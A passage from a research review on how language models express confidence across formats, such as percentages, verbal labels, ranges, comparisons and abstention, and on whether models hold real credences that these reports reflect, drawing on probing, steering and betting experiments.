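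Changing only the numerical scale can alter the confidence a model reports. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions. On the usual scale from 0 to 100, each model's three most common numbers made up 78% to 92% of its replies. GPT-5.2 gave 95 in 42% of cases.

Another experiment changed the ends of the scale. On a scale from 60 to 100, where 60 means no confidence, a model that would state 50 on a scale from 0 to 100 should state 80. The models' answers stayed near the top of the new range instead of spreading across it. GPT-5.2's metacognitive efficiency, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones relative to performance on the task, fell from 0.92 to 0.69. On a scale from 3 to 38, the models gave numbers well outside the range in 9% to 21% of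 replies.

A scale from 0 to 20 worked slightly better than 0 to 100 for every model, with efficiency rising from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.82 to 0.89 for Llama 4 Maverick. Some of this gain may come from the measure, because Dai and Wang counted a confidence as high if it was above a fixed share of the scale, such as 90%. Only 10 passes that cutoff on a 0 to 10 scale, while both 19 and 20 pass on a 0 to 20 scale. They also scored each scale separately, and two scales can distinguish right answers from wrong ones equally well even if they give individual questions different values.

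### Model size and task

Small models' answers are probably less consistent across formats. Xia and colleagues provide the best evidence because they gave models of different sizes the same prompts. Models with 32 billion parameters or fewer were less consistent, especially when they had to pick a lettered option from the list of phrases. Bhattacharyya and colleagues also associate consistency with size, but the evidence from their four models is weaker. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the sizes of their models, and Llama's answers, with 70 billion parameters, were less consistent than those of Qwen, with 30 billion.

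Large models can also give confidence ratings that cluster at the top of the scale. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated a confidence of exactly 100 on 68% of Dai and Wang's questions and was right on 79% of those.

The task matters as well. Mazzaccara and colleagues compared only how often each format produced false certainty, but their figures imply contradictions on individual puzzles. If numerical answers expressed false certainty on 80% of the puzzles and verbal answers on 14%, then the number expressed certainty and the words did not on at least 66% of them. The researchers counted a 5 on a scale from 1 to 5 as certain and anything lower as uncertain.

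The prompt may have contributed to this result, because the model had to rate its confidence "about the answer to the yes/no question" without first giving an answer. A model could give a 5 because it was sure that nobody could tell where the pencil was. The test also covered only one small model, with its reasoning mode off.

Mixing easy and hard tasks can make an overall correlation misleadingly high or low. Ghosh and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.086 between stated confidence and an estimate from the models' internal activations. After they calibrated both measures separately for each combination of model and question set, the correlation rose to 0.83, mostly because some combinations were much harder than others. Their correlations between formats also combine models and subjects, so the formats may agree more or less within a single model and subject.

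The conflict over numbers and labels therefore probably arises because small models rarely leave the top of the scale and because some labels resemble numbers more closely than others. The studies differ in models, tasks, labels and statistics all at once, so they can't show how much each cause contributes. Researchers could help separate the causes by swapping the methods, giving Qwen2.5 7B the ten ordered phrases and GPT-5.2 mini the five labels and the option to pass.

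### The closest existing test

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) comes closest to comparing several formats on the same answers. Kumaran had four models answer multiple-choice questions without reasoning, then asked for their confidence as one of ten labels and as a number from 0 to 100. Later, he showed each model its answer again and asked whether to give it to a user or abstain. He also calculated confidence from the token probabilities.

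Kumaran describes the labels and numbers as only partially correlated, even though the label prompt printed a probability range beside each label, such as 0.8 to 0.9 for "highly likely", which should have made the two almost interchangeable. Labels predicted the later decision better in Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, while numbers predicted it better in GPT-4o and Qwen3 235B. For Gemma 4 on one question set, more than 98% of the numbers were 100, so they were of little use for ranking the answers.

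Both formats predicted the decision to abstain better than they predicted whether the answer was right. The median difference in AUROC was 0.13 for labels and 0.20 for numbers, compared with 0.02 for token probabilities. Numbers and decisions were therefore related in these larger models, unlike in the small ones that Ghosh and colleagues tested. The experiment didn't include ranges or comparisons between questions.

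### A test that crosses every format

A full test would have a model answer a set of questions once, then ask about the same answers in every format. Each request should go in a new chat, with the answer pasted in, so that the model can't adjust a later reply to fit an earlier one. Pasting seems to do little harm. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) found that it changed a model's stated confidence by at most 2.2 points on average in any of 20 combinations of model and question set. Every request would also need to attribute the answer to the same source, because Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models are more confident in an answer when it is presented as their own than when it is attributed to the user.

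A test that includes token probabilities must also keep the text before the answer the same. Kim and Kang measured the token probabilities of identical answers after different prompts. After a bare question, the probabilities had an average AUROC of 0.568, below the 0.702 of the stated confidences. After the prompt that had originally produced the answers, their average was 0.757, so the choice of prompt determined which measure scored higher.

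The next table lists what agreement would require. A "probability range" is a range for the chance that an answer is right.

| Formats | What agreement requires | Example of a contradiction | Tested on the same questions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage and word | The word fits the percentage | 80% and "unlikely" | Yes |
| Percentage or word, and answer-or-pass | The model passes only when its confidence is too low to justify answering | 90%, then a pass when the threshold is 67% | Yes |
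| Percentage and comparison | The answer with the higher percentage wins | Suez 80%, Panama 70%, but "surer about Panama" | No |
| Word and comparison | The answer with the stronger word wins | Suez "almost certain", Panama "possible", but "surer about Panama" | No |
| Percentage and probability range | The percentage lies inside the range | 80% and "50% to 70%" | No |
| Word and probability range | The word fits some part of the range | "Unlikely" and "70% to 90%" | No |
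| Comparison and probability range | If two ranges don't overlap, the answer with the higher one wins | Suez 70% to 90%, Panama 40% to 60%, but "surer about Panama" | No |
| Credible interval and percentage | The interval gets its stated probability when the model judges it later | 90% for 1865 to 1873, then 60% for the same years | No |
| Credible interval and word or comparison | The model describes a 90% interval as very likely to contain the value, and more likely to contain it than not | 90% for 1865 to 1873, then "probably outside" | No |

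"No" means that no published study appears to have checked the replies against each other.

Researchers should judge whether a word fits a percentage by the range of numbers that the same model gives for the word, not by how people read it. The round trips that Petridis and colleagues ran could supply these numbers.

Some disagreement would occur even if the format had no effect, so the test needs a baseline. Suppose a model's percentages for Suez and Panama average 80 and 70, each with a standard deviation of 5 points across requests. If the variation follows a bell curve, Panama will get the higher figure about 8% of the time, and two separate rounds of percentages will disagree about the order about 14% of the time. Only disagreement between percentages and comparisons beyond that rate would be evidence that the model answers inconsistently across formats.

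Many comparisons would be untestable because the model gives both answers the same percentage, so neither choice could contradict it. If GPT-5.2 states 95 for 42% of answers, at least 18% of randomly chosen pairs will be tied. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, which states 100 for 68% of answers, at least 47% of pairs will be. Researchers would also have to report how wide the ranges are and how well each format separates right answers from wrong ones. Otherwise, a model that answered "70%", "likely" and "0% to 100%" to every question would appear very consistent.

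Some of the data needed to test whether formats agree may already exist. Shrivastava and colleagues collected both percentages and comparisons for the same questions, and Yang, Muandet and colleagues collected both single confidences and probability ranges. Both groups scored each format against the answer key. If they kept the individual replies, they could count how often the comparisons matched the order of the percentages, and how often the single confidence fell inside the range.

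## Whether the reports reflect an underlying degree of belief

If someone says they are 80% sure that the Suez Canal opened in 1869, then says 60% an hour later without having learned anything new, we may suspect that they misreported their degree of belief at least once. A model's conflicting answers can be misreports in this sense only if the model has a degree of belief to report.

### What researchers mean by a model's confidence

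Keeling and Street (2024) argue in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* that researchers who attribute credences, or degrees of belief, to models mean it literally. They also argue that models plausibly have credences, but that current methods may fail to measure them even if they do.

Keeling and Street's case for the literal meaning starts from how researchers talk. "The model is 75% confident that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*" looks like a statement of fact, and researchers support such statements with measurements, so they seem to think there is a fact to measure. Keeling and Street then rule out two other interpretations. The statement can't be shorthand for a token probability, because researchers attribute confidence in claims about films and cities, not only about which token comes next. It also can't be just a label for whatever useful number a procedure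 extracts from the model. Many researchers want models to be honest about their own confidence, and Lin and colleagues warned that a model could be calibrated just by imitating a calibrated person. That warning makes sense only if the model's own confidence is something other than the calibrated number.

This argument applies to what researchers generally mean, but some may mean something weaker. For example, an engineer who wants to be warned of wrong answers needs only a number that predicts errors.

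### Do models have credences?

Keeling and Street use "credence" to mean a real state inside the model that helps cause its behaviour, as a person's confidence that it will rain helps explain why they take an umbrella. A computer could have such a state if a state counts as a credence because of its role rather than its physical material.

They look for abilities that degrees of confidence would explain. For example, a model that navigates a simulated environment with text commands and then describes the layout may have degrees of confidence about where things are, or it may just be using patterns in language. They don't use what models say about themselves as evidence, because training on human text would teach a model to talk about confidence whether or not it had any.

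Probes offer more direct evidence, since they can often distinguish true statements from false ones using a model's activations. But these activations might not work like beliefs, and even if they do, the beliefs might not come in degrees. Keeling and Street find the evidence for credences inconclusive.

### Would the usual methods measure them?

A single stated confidence is a poor measure of a credence because the software picks tokens partly at random, so the model could have given another number. Averaging many replies reduces this problem. Settings such as temperature also affect how much the answers vary, so Keeling and Street suggest using a temperature of 1 and excluding no tokens, which keeps the probabilities the model learned in training. Even with these settings, they see no established reason why the spread of answers should match a credence.

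Token probabilities are probabilities of words, so they don't directly give a model's credence, or degree of belief, in a claim. Suppose a model answers a question about *Fight Club* with "yes" (probability 0.50), "sure" (0.10), "no" (0.20), "probably" (0.12) or something irrelevant (0.08). Counting only "yes" gives a credence of 50%, and adding "sure" gives 60%. Dividing that 60% by the total for "yes", "sure" and "no" gives 75%. Keeling and Street reject all three calculations. Even the last one leaves out "probably", which also expresses an opinion, and there is no obvious way to include it. Rewording the question can also change the result.

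In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) define a model's credence by the calculation that gives 75%. They leave out words like "probably" so that experiments can test whether a model's hedges match its credence. This is a reasonable answer to the objection about "probably", but it doesn't deal with rewording, because their definition uses the question "Is it the case that...?" and another wording might give 60%.

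### Do the rules of coherence apply?

Hofweber and colleagues argue that the rules of rationality don't apply to a model that has only learned to predict text, just as they don't apply to a toaster. A false belief is defective, but the internal states of such a model work as they should whenever they help to predict the text, even if the text is false. These states are therefore not beliefs, even if they represent the world. The training text also contradicts itself, so a model that learned it well might give more than 50% to both a claim and its negation without malfunctioning.

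Further training that rewards true answers gives the internal states a new purpose. They can then be beliefs, and the accuracy argument for coherence applies to them. But human raters reward answers they believe are true, and some of those answers may be false.

On this view, incoherence in a chatbot can be a real failing, but it is hard to identify as one because contradictory answers may come either from a failure to aim at truth or from successfully learning contradictory text. Hofweber and colleagues propose separating these causes by training models from scratch on text in which researchers control the contradictions.

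### Inferring a belief from choices

Some philosophers think a system has a belief if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it holds the belief and is rational. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tested whether such predictions work for nine models. The models judged whether patients had chronic kidney disease, which player was the hidden enemy in games of Werewolf, and how social science experiments would turn out.

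Each subject had 500 cases, and each case had 16 prompts. The model had to give a probability in three of them and make a decision in the other 13. Most of the decisions came in three equivalent versions. For example, the model might be told to act if the probability was above one third, to decide whether to act given that a missed case was twice as bad as a false alarm, or to choose whether to take a bet that won two points if the event happened and lost one if it didn't. In all three, the model should act if the probability is above one third.

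Smolin and Wilder then looked for one number per case that would predict all the replies. For the most capable models, this number ordered replies correctly about 80% to 95% of the time. Adding a second number didn't detectably improve the predictions. For the best models, the stated probability alone gave over 90% of the improvement over chance that all the other replies gave together. Weaker models were less predictable and often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to act on the equivalent threshold. GPT-5.6 Terra showed almost no such difference.

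This is good evidence that the words and choices of strong models have a common source. But a formula that calculated a patient's risk of kidney disease from their records and used the result to answer all 16 prompts would also pass. Anyone who defines belief purely by prediction must either accept that the formula has beliefs or add another condition. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept their results and still deny that models have beliefs.

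*Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) infers a model's belief from the threshold at which its decision changes. If a model acts at every threshold up to 40% and at none above it, its choices imply a belief of about 40%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash had a single switch point in at least 95% of cases. In cases with a single switch point, stated and inferred beliefs agreed more closely for these two models and GPT-5.5 than for Llama 4 and Qwen 3.6.

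*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) applies a stricter test to GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. The test doesn't require knowing which outcomes a model prefers. Suppose a model states a 30% chance of illness for each of 100 patients but diagnoses 20 of them as ill. If those 20 are ill more often than the other 80, the model's diagnoses contain information that its stated probability left out.

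This happened in all 16 combinations of four diagnostic tasks and four model settings (GPT-5 ran at two levels of reasoning effort). Knowing the model's choice reduced the error in predicting the patient's condition by about 5% on average for GPT-5 at high effort and for DeepSeek R1, and by 15% on average for Llama 4 Scout. In nine combinations, choices clearly shifted in a consistent direction as the stated probability rose. Six were inconclusive, and one, Llama 4 Scout on children with fever, clearly failed.

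Rounding or noise in a model's reports can cause these failures even if its reports and decisions both reflect the same credence. Suppose its credence is 25% for some patients and 35% for others, and it rounds both to 30% in its reports. It will probably diagnose more of the patients in the 35% group, and if its credences are at all accurate, more of that group will be ill.

### Confidence as commitment

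Kumaran found that stated confidence is a better predictor of whether a model will later stand by an answer than of whether the answer is correct. This also held for four reasoning models, in 15 of 16 combinations of model and question set. Across all his tests, the AUROC was on average 0.16 higher for the decision to stand by an answer than for correctness.

A degree of belief that guides a model's decisions would also predict those decisions better than it predicts correctness. If a model withholds every answer in which its confidence is below 60%, its confidence predicts its decisions perfectly, however often its answers are wrong. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that could be predicted from token probabilities, which he used to measure the evidence for an answer. In the four non-reasoning models, the remainder of the labelled confidence still predicted the decision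 (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). He concludes that stated confidence mainly reflects readiness to commit to an answer.

A mistaken credence could produce the same results. Suppose a model is too sure of its answers about famous people, for reasons that its token probabilities don't capture. It will state high confidence in those answers and stand by them, but the extra confidence won't make them more likely to be right. The results are strong evidence that stated confidence and commitment share a source, but that source could be a poor estimate of correctness.

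Kumaran looked for this source in the activations of Gemma 4 31B. Immediately after the model answered, and before it saw the prompt about withholding answers, a probe predicted its later decision with an AUROC of 0.94, while another predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of only 0.66. Before the model answered, the AUROC for the decision was 0.68, so most of the signal appeared while it was answering.

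He then steered the model by changing its activations while it ran. Pushing them towards the pattern for low stated confidence made the model withhold more answers, even after he removed the part of the pattern shared with token probabilities. This shows that activity related to stated confidence can affect whether the model answers.

The activations also formed two clusters, whose sizes matched the shares of answers the model kept and withheld. This pattern looks more like a yes-or-no commitment than a degree of belief, though a probe trained to separate two groups may exaggerate the division.

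### Directions for accuracy and stated confidence

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, trained two kinds of probe on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. One estimated how often the model would answer a question correctly in 50 attempts, and the other the confidence it would state without solving the problem. Each probe uses one direction in the model's activations. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. In Qwen2.5 7B, the cosine between the two probes' directions was below 0.04 in every layer, and Miao and Ungar report that the directions were also nearly independent in the other two models.

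The geometry is weaker evidence of separate signals than it sounds, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles, and readings along perpendicular directions can still rise and fall together from question to question. The result also depends on how the researchers find the directions. When Miao and Ungar subtracted the average activations for low values from those for high values, the cosine was 0.26 if the model only rated its confidence and −0.63 if it also solved the problem in the same reply.

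They then used the accuracy probe to set a target confidence for each question and steered the model towards stating that figure. On mathematics problems, this reduced the ECE from 0.15 to 0.04 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.35 to 0.03 for Mistral 7B and from 0.36 to 0.11 for Qwen2.5 7B.

Miao and Ungar conclude that models contain accurate information about their chances of being right but fail to report it. The probe results support the first part, although the probe may only detect which questions look hard. The successful steering adds little support, because the method should work with any accurate target, including a teacher's estimate of how often the model solves each problem. The evidence would be stronger if changing the accuracy signal altered the model's own decisions, such as whether to withhold an answer.

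### How well a belief survives other beliefs

Two beliefs can be equally strong but differ in how easily other information weakens them. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) measure this by pairing a belief with every other claim in the test that the model doesn't reject. The belief's stability is the share of those claims that, when taken as given, leave its probability above the model's threshold for belief. If a model still believes that Surat is in India when given any one of 880 out of 1,000 other claims, that belief's stability is 0.88. The researchers estimate these probabilities with probes, using sentences of the form "Given x, P".

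The tests covered 12 open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Average stability was typically 0.88 for city locations, 0.71 for the medical uses of drugs and 0.74 for word definitions. A belief's probability typically explained less than half of the variation in its stability.

To test the link with behaviour, they paired beliefs of similar probability and challenged the model three times on each. The less stable belief moved more on average in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject. But the 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero in only 12, and in one of those the more stable belief moved more.

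Stability may measure how much irrelevant text disturbs the probe's reading rather than how well a model's beliefs support one another. Most claims about where cities are have no bearing on each other, so a model with consistent beliefs should score close to 1 on that subject. Dies and colleagues also found that the absolute scores depended on how they estimated the probabilities.

### Three explanations for inconsistent reports

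A model that gives conflicting reports might have one credence, with each format adding noise or a fixed distortion to the report. It might instead have a spread of credences and no exact value to report. Or it might have no credence until a prompt arrives, and construct an answer from whatever the prompt leads it to retrieve.

| | One credence, noisy formats | A spread of credences | Answers constructed for each prompt |
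|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating a question | Replies scatter around one value | Replies can fall anywhere in the range | Replies scatter around a value that depends on the prompt |
| Changing an irrelevant detail | No change on average, apart from any fixed distortion | The reply can move within the range | The reply can move by any amount |
| Predicting choices from stated numbers | Works once the distortions are known | Fails when the range includes the point at which the best choice changes | Works if different prompts lead to similar constructions |
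| Offering bets for and against an event at the same odds | A model that doesn't mind risk accepts at least one, or is indifferent | The model may refuse both | Depends on how the prompt describes the bets |

How likely an event is shouldn't depend on how bad it would be to be wrong about it. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) compared the probabilities that models stated with and without this information in the prompt. Repeating the same prompt typically changed the figure by 9 to 11 points, while adding the information changed it by 11 to 22 points, with the larger changes in Llama and DeepSeek. Noise could explain an 11-point change, but not all of a 22-point change. Yamin and colleagues found that mentioning a scoring rule affected Llama 4 Scout much more than repetition did, but not GPT-5 or DeepSeek R1.

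For some models, then, a single credence with random noise isn't enough to explain the reports. Adding a fixed distortion for each type of prompt could explain them, and so could a wide spread of credences.

Reasoning also changes the answers. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about the same case several times, then asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation within a case came from differences in the reasoning. This fits the idea that models construct their answers, but a person who thinks through a problem twice may also reach two different credences. A credence might therefore belong to one chat and not to the model as a whole, which also fits Filbry and colleagues' finding that answers are more coherent within a chat.

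The consistency of the strongest models seems to favour a single underlying degree of belief, but these models could also be constructing an answer each time they are asked. A model that reliably constructs the same answer from the same facts will behave as if it had a stored degree of belief, just as a calculator gives 408 for 17 × 24 every time without storing the answer.

Evidence from inside a model could help separate these explanations. In Gemma 4, the internal state that predicted commitment existed before the prompt about withholding answers, so that prompt didn't create it. But the prompt showed the model its answer again, so the model may have reconstructed the state rather than retained it.

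The idea that models hold a spread of credences has had the least direct testing. In the experiments by Yang, Muandet and colleagues, models tended to choose the answer with the highest lower probability, as a cautious agent with a spread might. Weaker models' reluctance to bet also fits this idea. A cautious model whose credences run from 30% to 60% would refuse a bet that is worth taking only above 33.3%. However, a dislike of risk or a learned aversion to gambling would have the same effect.

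Smolin and Wilder offered only bets on the event. Researchers could also offer bets against it at the same odds, and do the same for a lottery with known chances. A model with a spread of credences might refuse both sides of the bet on the event but accept one side of the lottery bet, while a model that dislikes risk or gambling should be reluctant in both cases.
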